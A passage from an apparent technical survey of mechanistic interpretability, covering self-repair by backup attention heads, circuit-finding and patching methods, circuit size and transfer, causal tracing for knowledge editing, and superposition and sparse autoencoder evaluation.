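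A set of components may also be able to produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use them to do so. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for small sets of neurons inside attention heads that could switch on a task, such as translating a word into French. Changing 1 to 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was typically enough, and often worked as well as putting ten examples in the prompt. When only a few neurons could change, sets spread over several layers clearly did better than sets from one layer. But the search also tuned how strongly to change each neuron. Showing that the model relies on these neurons when it reads the ten examples would require removing them during an ordinary run.

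Removal has the opposite weakness, since it can break a behaviour by damaging something that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for this by removing the heads found for one task and measuring the damage to others. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by one gradient-based method disrupted the target task as much as the best alternatives did on four of five tasks. On three of the five, however, it damaged the other tasks more on average than the target.

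### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Removing a component can also fail to show that it matters. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching without those heads and found other heads that now wrote the right name, and they labelled the eight strongest as backups. Four of these behave much like name movers, while the rest have a mixture of attention patterns.

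In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated the name movers and measured how the other heads' contributions changed. On their own prompts, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and the name movers directly contributed 2.52. Without them, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only to 2.29. The paper concentrates on the eight backups, but the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Part of this rise probably came from the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads lowered the right name's logit less after the name movers were removed, and that one of them began to raise it.

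A test that ignores compensation can therefore rank components incorrectly by importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied ordinary patching to each group, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. These results would make the heads that normally copy the name seem less important than the backups that replace them.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate when components are removed because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it.

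McGrath and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also disrupts later layers that use the output. In the examples the researchers examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

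Comparing the two effects is an easy way to check for self-repair. If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, something is probably compensating for it, so the small total effect isn't evidence that the component is unused.

### Finding backups by removing heads together

Gong and colleagues showed that removing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect. Removing each of the three name movers and eight backups separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. For random sets of the same size, the effects were roughly additive. The drop of 1.30 is about half of the original logit difference of 2.57, so these eleven heads do not account for the whole preference.

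Their method, conditional co-ablation, searches for backups to a set of heads $S$ that the researcher already considers important:

1. Remove each other head $u$ from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove $S$, then remove each $u$ as well, and measure the further change.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

If $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the set $M$, the score is

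$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens the model considers likely. An idle backup has a small second term and a large first one. An irrelevant head has two small terms, and a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

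With the name movers as $S$, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best of the standard attribution methods, which score heads in the intact model, reached 67%. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers also needs only the intact model, and it reached 93%. But removing the heads it ranked highest matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely. When $S$ was instead a set of three unrelated heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the 94% figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. Only four of the top eight heads in the name-mover ranking were known backups. The other four may still contribute to the repair, because holding all eight at their normal output after removing the name movers lowered the result by a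 further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups also made it respond more like the full model when the name movers were removed. The gap between their responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

The search needs two model runs per head on each prompt and no gradients. With 48 prompts on one GPU, it took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher still has to supply the first set of important heads.

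Co-ablation's advantage over other methods is less clear outside GPT-2. Gong and colleagues tested how well eight more models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, continued repeated sequences. Removing the heads that co-ablation selected did more damage than removing random ones in every model, but AtP*, a gradient-based method, did about as well on average. On the original task, AtP* also nearly matched co-ablation (93.8% against 94.1%) when it too compared the model before and after the removal. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from that comparison, however a head's effect is measured.

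### Holding the rest of the model fixed

Another remedy is to stop the backups from responding. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch a target while holding some components downstream of it at their original values. In the IOI circuit, this raised the name movers' effect from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' from 0.74 to 0.60, so the backups no longer misleadingly ranked above the name movers. Wang and colleagues found the name movers before the backups because path patching already froze all the other heads.

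Usually nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed or which to patch together, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, a search method that tries many combinations. It gives each head a trainable score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring those with high scores. It patches each set with values from the corrupted prompt while holding none, half or all of the downstream heads fixed. It then raises the scores of heads in the sets where patching does the most damage. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and shrink during training.

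The tests covered five tasks, including IOI and two-digit addition, in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average scores, where 1 is the maximum and small circuits count for more:

| Method | Damage from removing the circuit | Faithfulness | Damage to the target task minus damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
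| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the new method only matched ordinary patching. The tuned version scored higher, but the comparison favours it because it used the highest-scoring settings for each task and measure. Training on sets of several heads improved all three scores compared with training on single heads. Holding all the downstream heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but lowered the other two scores.

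This result is disappointing, given how sensibly the technique ranked the IOI heads. One reason may be that patching a head and its backup together already reveals their joint effect, so holding other heads fixed adds little. The final scores also came from runs in which nothing was held fixed, so backups could compensate again. A head's contribution to normal operation, which is needed to explain how the model works, is different from the damage caused by losing the head, which matters to someone trying to disable a behaviour.

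The method's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. For Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. Training time doesn't depend on the number of heads, so the method was 2 to 8 times slower than ordinary patching on the two smaller models, which have fewer heads.

### Patches that create the effect they find

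Self-repair hides components that matter. Patching can also make a component seem to matter when it doesn't, especially if the researcher replaces only one direction within its activation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network stores its input $x$ in three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third unit plus twice the second. The output therefore equals $x$ and comes only from the third unit, because the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

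Patching a run on input 1 from a run on input 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit, which normally determines the output, unchanged. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output but normally never does.

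MLP layers have many dimensions that allow this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. The paper tested MLP layer 8 (the ninth of twelve, because numbering starts at 0), which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

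The experiment used gradient descent to find a direction whose patching would make the model switch names, working with pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. It then did the same in the residual stream just after that layer. The figures show how far each patch reduced the preference for the right name, and anything above 100% means that the average preference switched to the wrong one:

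| What the patch replaces | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

These comparisons separate the two cases. If a direction carries the information, removing the part that later components can't read should make little difference, and patching the whole activation should also work. Only the residual stream direction passes. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so "disconnected" there means unread by the three name movers. In a further control, the search found an even stronger direction after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices.

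In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and they attributed the examples in real models to the training and evaluation set-up. The tiny network shows that the definition depends on a choice of coordinates, because after a suitable rotation of its hidden units, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the input. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Anyone who claims locality has already named the MLP as a separate component, so the check still applies to that claim.

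### What should count for and against locality

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind causal claims from patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate any dormant pathway, and the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section stating assumptions of this kind.

The IOI circuit fails the completeness test. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should respond alike if the circuit is complete. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the two, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Measuring faithfulness did not reveal that parts were missing. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's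 logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. There is good evidence that a few heads carry the decisive information, but not that these 26 are the whole mechanism.

| Verdict | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For | A small set preserves the behaviour alone, and removing it with its backups ends the behaviour but spares other tasks. Random sets of equal size do neither. | The set is enough, needed and specific. |
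| For, at one step | Swapping the whole output of a few components reverses the answer, as with the S-inhibition heads. | The deciding information passes through them, wherever the model computed it. |
| Against | Even a search over joint removals finds no small set that the behaviour needs. | Backups can't explain the failure if the search removes them too. |
| Against the proposed circuit | The circuit and the model respond differently to the same removals. | Parts outside the circuit also do the work. |
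| Against the proposed component | One direction works, but neither its connected part nor the whole activation does. | The patch probably woke a dormant pathway. |
| Undecided | Removing one component changes little. | It may be irrelevant, or a backup may have replaced it. |
| Undecided | Restoring one component brings the answer back. | It may only carry a result from elsewhere. |
| Undecided | Removal ends the behaviour, but nobody has tested other tasks. | The component may serve many tasks. |

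## How small the responsible part is and whether it stays put

The IOI circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's attention heads. A smaller circuit is more useful because there are fewer parts to inspect or edit. The circuit also has to remain correct when the prompts change or a developer fine-tunes the model. A circuit can pass every test in the previous section and still be large or fail after such changes, so size and stability need separate tests.

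### Drawing a size curve

A size curve plots faithfulness and completeness against the number of units in the circuit:

1. Score every unit on one set of inputs, by patching or by a gradient method.
2. Keep the $k$ highest-scoring units, ablate the rest and measure faithfulness on new inputs. Then ablate only those $k$ units and measure completeness, since other components may make up for the circuit once it is gone.
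3. Repeat for sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300.
4. Do the same for random sets of equal size, and for a control task that the model doesn't perform.
5. Report the smallest $k$ at which both scores are within a tolerance chosen in advance.

The curve gives only an upper limit on the circuit's size, because a better ranking might find a smaller one. It also doesn't have to rise steadily, because leaving out components that lower the right answer's score can push faithfulness above 1. The tolerance therefore has to apply on both sides of 1.

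Comparing circuits also requires a rule for how many connections to include. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used three: the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.85. A conclusion that holds under all three doesn't depend on which of these cutoffs is used.

### The choice of unit changes the size

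One of the smallest circuits in a large model is for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by their effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence types. That is at most 0.04% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and it may be less because a neuron used at two token positions is counted twice.

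The result depends on where in the MLP it is measured. The MLP's output is $m = Wh$, where $h$ holds the neurons' activations and the matrix $W$ maps them into the residual stream. Circuits made of coordinates of $m$ had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons.

Suppose a single neuron carries the information. A researcher who measures $h$ has to keep only one number. But the neuron's column of $W$ generally has nonzero values in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so measuring $m$ means keeping most of them to preserve the same information. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output coordinates lack.

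Circuit size also depended on the ranking method. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, and found that neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The difference disappeared when they switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients. Some of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from a poor ranking of the neurons.

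The figure of 200 leaves out much of the mechanism, because the test ablated only MLP neurons and the attention heads that carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb kept working. The circuit is also much larger when measured in connections. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Although subject-verb agreement involves few neurons, a full description of how they interact would still be long.

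### A circuit of 79 heads, or 189

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found a less compact mechanism. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B and two models of similar size a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, then an unlabeled sentence. In Qwen3-4B, attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the label token that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose sentences match the new one and copy those labels. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

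To test whether the heads they had identified were enough, they replaced the output of every other head at the final token with its output on another prompt that used the same labels. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

| Heads kept, of 1,152 | Margin with symbol labels | Margin with rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
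| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the second row as about 60% of the margin, although it works out at 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. They needed 189 heads, 16% of the total, to close the gap, and they call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But those 189 heads produce more than twice the intact model's margin, so the larger circuit is further from the model's behaviour than the smaller one. This is probably because many of the heads it leaves out reduce the margin, and a complete account of the behaviour would have to include them.

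The test also covers only the last step, because heads at earlier positions, including those that write the classes into the label tokens, ran as usual. The result depends heavily on the replacement values. When these were averages over ordinary text, the margin fell to about −0.8 whether the researchers kept the identified heads, a random set or no heads.

The model uses so many heads partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. Removing 17 of 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare-word labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this drop only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result. Since amplifying these three did not fully compensate for removing the others, the others evidently contribute something that the three lack.

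### Training small circuits into a model

A developer can train a model to have small circuits instead of searching for them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that learned to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

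They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks to a fixed standard. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one model, the circuit that decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

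The circuit for closing nested lists led to a testable prediction. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another uses that average to decide whether the list needs two closing brackets. In a long list the average should fall, so the model should wrongly close only one bracket. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers hadn't selected the circuit for its behaviour on long lists.

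Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one and translate between their activations. In an early test, changing the "quote type" unit in the sparse model made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other quotation mark.

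Small circuits can also be misleading, because a search with enough units to choose from can assemble one for something the model doesn't do. A replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, then applied the same search to a nonsense task. The "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and the model had no reason to predict either pairing. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for choosing between "he" and "she".

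Some units changed function in the pruned circuit. One, for example, responded to questions there but not in the original model. The replication mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the OpenAI work, and its author suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. They are also a good reason to include a nonsense task in any size curve, because a circuit of 30 units is weak evidence for a mechanism if the nonsense task also needs only 30.

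### Whether a circuit works on other inputs

To test whether a circuit stays the same, a researcher can find one circuit on inputs of type $i$ and another on inputs of type $j$, then evaluate both on type $j$. If $F_j(C)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on those inputs, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

$$\text{shortfall}_{i \to j} = F_j(C_j) - F_j(C_i).$$

The shortfall has to exceed what chance differences between samples would produce. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 32 versions of the tasks, which differed in syntax (such as active or passive sentences), complexity (two or three people) or subject matter (names or single letters). Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's connections.

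The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7, so 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. One of the largest failures came from a task in which each prompt is a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, followed by a question about what is in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

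Not every change had this effect. All nine pairs for continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. Kisako and colleagues also found similar circuits for arithmetic in digits and in number words, across five models. The circuit did change when they asked a model to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. So the task seems to matter more here than how the input is written. The failures in Rai and colleagues' study partly fit this pattern, since a third person or an eighth object may require extra steps and not just different words.

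Many of the 86 one-way transfers may occur simply because the harder version needs everything the easier one does and something more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Comparing lists of connections is a poor substitute for testing transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and it fell only to 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

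A researcher who finds one circuit for a mixed dataset may not notice any of this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the task about boxes, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits for the separate tasks scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own task, but −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles all of it the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, finding a circuit for each group, and then checking whether each circuit also works on the other groups.

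### Whether architecture decides

If circuits spread out as models grow, locality will be less useful for the largest models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that whether circuits spread out depends more on the type of attention than on model size. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own keys and values, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Pythia uses multi-head attention, and Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention.

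The experiment removed heads one after another, in order of importance, until 80% of the performance was gone. For factual recall, the figures below come from facts that every model in the family knew:

| Model | IOI | Repeated sequences | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
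| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The families clearly differ, and size has no consistent effect within either. But six models from two families provide only one comparison between architectures. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Their prompt formats for factual recall differed too. The choice of facts also made a large difference. When each model was tested on all the facts it knew, Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals instead of 93. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of removals for factual recall is eight in the text but one in the table.

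The counts may not use the same unit. According to the paper, removing shared keys and values disrupts every head that uses them. If the experiment removed shared keys and values, each removal disabled six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 and one in Pythia.

In the two larger Qwen models, the single critical head was in the first layer for both IOI and factual recall. Damage there could disrupt the processing of almost any text, so the result may show that the model needs this layer for everything, not that it recalls facts there. The control for IOI doesn't address this because it removed a random head from a middle layer. A better control would remove the critical head and measure performance on unrelated text.

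There is also evidence against a general effect of grouped-query attention. All three models that Gao and Gao studied use it, yet the models' circuits for labelling sentences are spread over many heads. In Qwen3-4B, removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14. Sharing keys and values evidently doesn't guarantee a compact circuit. Because the tasks and ablations differ, this doesn't rule out a smaller effect of architecture. Isolating the effect would require pairs of models trained on the same data with the same recipe but with different types of attention.

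### Whether a circuit survives fine-tuning

Some methods find the circuit for a task and fine-tune only its weights, freezing the rest of the model. This works best if the parts that matter before training still matter afterwards.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the effect of each connection before and during training, then added up the absolute changes. Connections involving attention generally changed more than those involving MLPs. Circuits also changed on examples that the model had answered perfectly before training, so learning the task doesn't fully explain the change.

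Part of this movement may be measurement error. Chen and colleagues compared circuits found from two random samples of the same data. Before any fine-tuning, the two rankings of connections had a correlation of only 0.63 for continuing repeated sequences and 0.78 for a set of biology questions. Two circuits from the same unchanged model would therefore be some distance apart. Attention circuits were usually less consistent between samples than MLP circuits, which could exaggerate how much the attention circuits moved. Subtracting the distance between the unchanged model's two circuits from the measured movement would give a fairer estimate.

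The practical test, training only the circuit, is more convincing. On arithmetic, training only the 800 components of the original circuit gave no clear advantage over training 800 random ones, although both did better than training the whole model. A component here is a single weight matrix, such as the one that computes a head's keys. Across nine circuit sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for circuits and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random sets.

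The paper reports the best results at 3,000 to 3,500 components, when the trainable set included nearly 80% of the total. That percentage measures how much was trainable, not how much of the circuit stayed in place, and the differences in results are so small that the optimum is uncertain. Still, if the best set includes most of the model, finding the circuit first has achieved little. Using the circuit from an already fine-tuned copy worked better, which supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date, but this requires fine-tuning the model once to find which components to train.

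Other mechanisms seem more durable. Gao and Gao report that the heads that copied labels in a base model still copied them after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The shortfall formula would allow a more direct comparison, with $i$ as the model before tuning and $j$ as the model after it.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Knowledge editing is a demanding use of locality, since it changes the weights of a few layers to replace one fact and should leave the rest alone. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to choose the layer. It uses three runs:

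1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" lowers the probability of "Paris".
3. In each restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but copies one stored activation back in.

The increase in the probability of "Paris" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that activation. Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, and edited the MLP weights there. Adding noise to the subject can exaggerate this peak compared with swapping in a different subject (see the section on measurement).

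In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer identified by tracing was the best one to edit. They found that a layer's tracing result was largely unrelated to how well editing it worked. Later work has mostly agreed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a follow-up study confirmed the result on more models. Its own method uses gradients for the old and new facts, rather than tracing, to choose layers.

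The traced layer also changes with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for methods that edit a single layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances of the same rules had theirs in layers 13 to 15, so the paper edits both groups of layers. Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), it was at layer 8 in a base Qwen3 model and layer 14 after instruction tuning.

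Inaccurate tracing can't fully explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the traced effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traced effect had declined. Two other ways of locating facts, based on gradients and on removing MLPs, still agreed with causal tracing in both models.

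Tracing looks for activations that can restore the original answer, while an edit only has to add something strong enough to override it. If layer 8 normally supplies "Paris", an edit at layer 12 can still write "Rome" over it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer, and a fact traced to one layer may be easier to change in another. A more reliable way to choose where to edit is to try several layers and measure both the new answer and the damage to other facts.

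## Testing whether features are sparse

Sparsity matters most in models that use superposition, where features that share a space can be read only if few of them are active at once.

### Why superposition needs sparsity

Suppose a model gives every feature a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $k$ features are active, each with a strength of +1 or −1. To check for another feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If the feature is absent, the reading should be 0. But two random directions overlap slightly, with a dot product that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each active feature adds one such overlap to the reading. Because the signs are random, the overlaps partly cancel, and the noise in the reading is

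$$\text{interference} \approx \sqrt{k/d}.$$

The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. At that width, 50 active features produce noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and 1,000 produce about 0.49. Suppose the layer treats a feature as present when its reading is beyond ±0.5. With 50 features active, that threshold is 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so on average fewer than one of 100,000 absent features would seem present. With 1,000 active, the threshold is only one standard deviation from zero, so about 31,000 of the absent features would seem present, and the layer would miss 16% of the present ones.

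The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model stores. If a model stores 100,000 features and each is active on 0.05% of inputs, then an average of 50 are active on any given input.

Real features don't have random directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they often occur together. This overlap makes each easier to detect when the other is present, but it causes problems when a text is about Christmas in July.

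Garg and colleagues worked out the capacity more exactly in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose there are $m$ features, at most $k$ are active, and every reading must be within a fixed error. The number of dimensions needed depends on how the model reads the features and on whether the reading must work for every combination:

| Requirement | Dimensions, up to a constant |
|---|---|
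| Any method of reading, every combination of $k$ features | $k \log(m/k)$ are enough |
| Linear reading, every combination | $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and at least $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary |
| Linear reading, random directions, most cases | $k \log m$ are enough |

The first row is a classical result about compressed signals, the second is Garg and colleagues' result, and the third is Vompa's. The $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign. The typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, so fifty of them add up to 0.78 in this case, compared with 0.11 if their signs are random.

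For example, with 100,000 features, 50 of them active, Vompa's conservative formula gives about 6,700 dimensions if every reading must be within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability. Doubling the number of stored features adds fewer than 300 dimensions, while doubling the number of active ones doubles the total.

These results show that a model can pack many features into one space and read them linearly only if most of them are inactive most of the time. They don't show that every feature is sparse, since a model could also reserve a few directions for features that are nearly always active.

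### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Most evidence about sparsity comes from SAEs. An SAE takes in an activation $h$, computes a long list of feature strengths $f$, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when one feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the original design, training minimises

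$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the feature strengths. A larger $\lambda$ makes active features more costly, so the SAE uses fewer of them.

Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

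In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary had 32 times as many features, or 73,728. L0 ranged from 80 to 320. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to activate few features at a time, so the rarity of their features can't be evidence that the model's own features are rare. An SAE with an L0 of 80 uses about 80 features on average to describe each activation, whether the model uses 8 or 8,000. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produced interpretable features even for transformers with random weights. Better evidence comes from measuring how much information a sparse description loses and testing whether the model's outputs depend on the features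 as the description implies.

### Testing a sparse description on the outputs

A basic check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, then measure the loss and the KL divergence from the original output. Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered. If the loss is 3.0 in the original model, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activation set to zero, the SAE recovers (12 − 3.2) / (12 − 3.0) = 98%. This percentage is so high only because setting the activation to zero does so much damage. A rise of 0.2 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability. Researchers should therefore report the raw increase next to the percentage. They should also report results for particular tasks, since an average over ordinary text can hide that the model has lost a rare ability.

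The next step is to ablate everything the description treats as irrelevant. Suppose 80 features are active on "The keys to the cabinet" and a researcher thinks five of them determine the choice of "are" over "is". If that is right, ablating the other 75 should leave the logit difference within the tolerance. They have to be ablated together, because 75 features that each contribute 0.02 logits add up to 1.5. The test is also worth running both with and without the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$ added back. If the behaviour survives only with the error, part of the mechanism is outside the dictionary.

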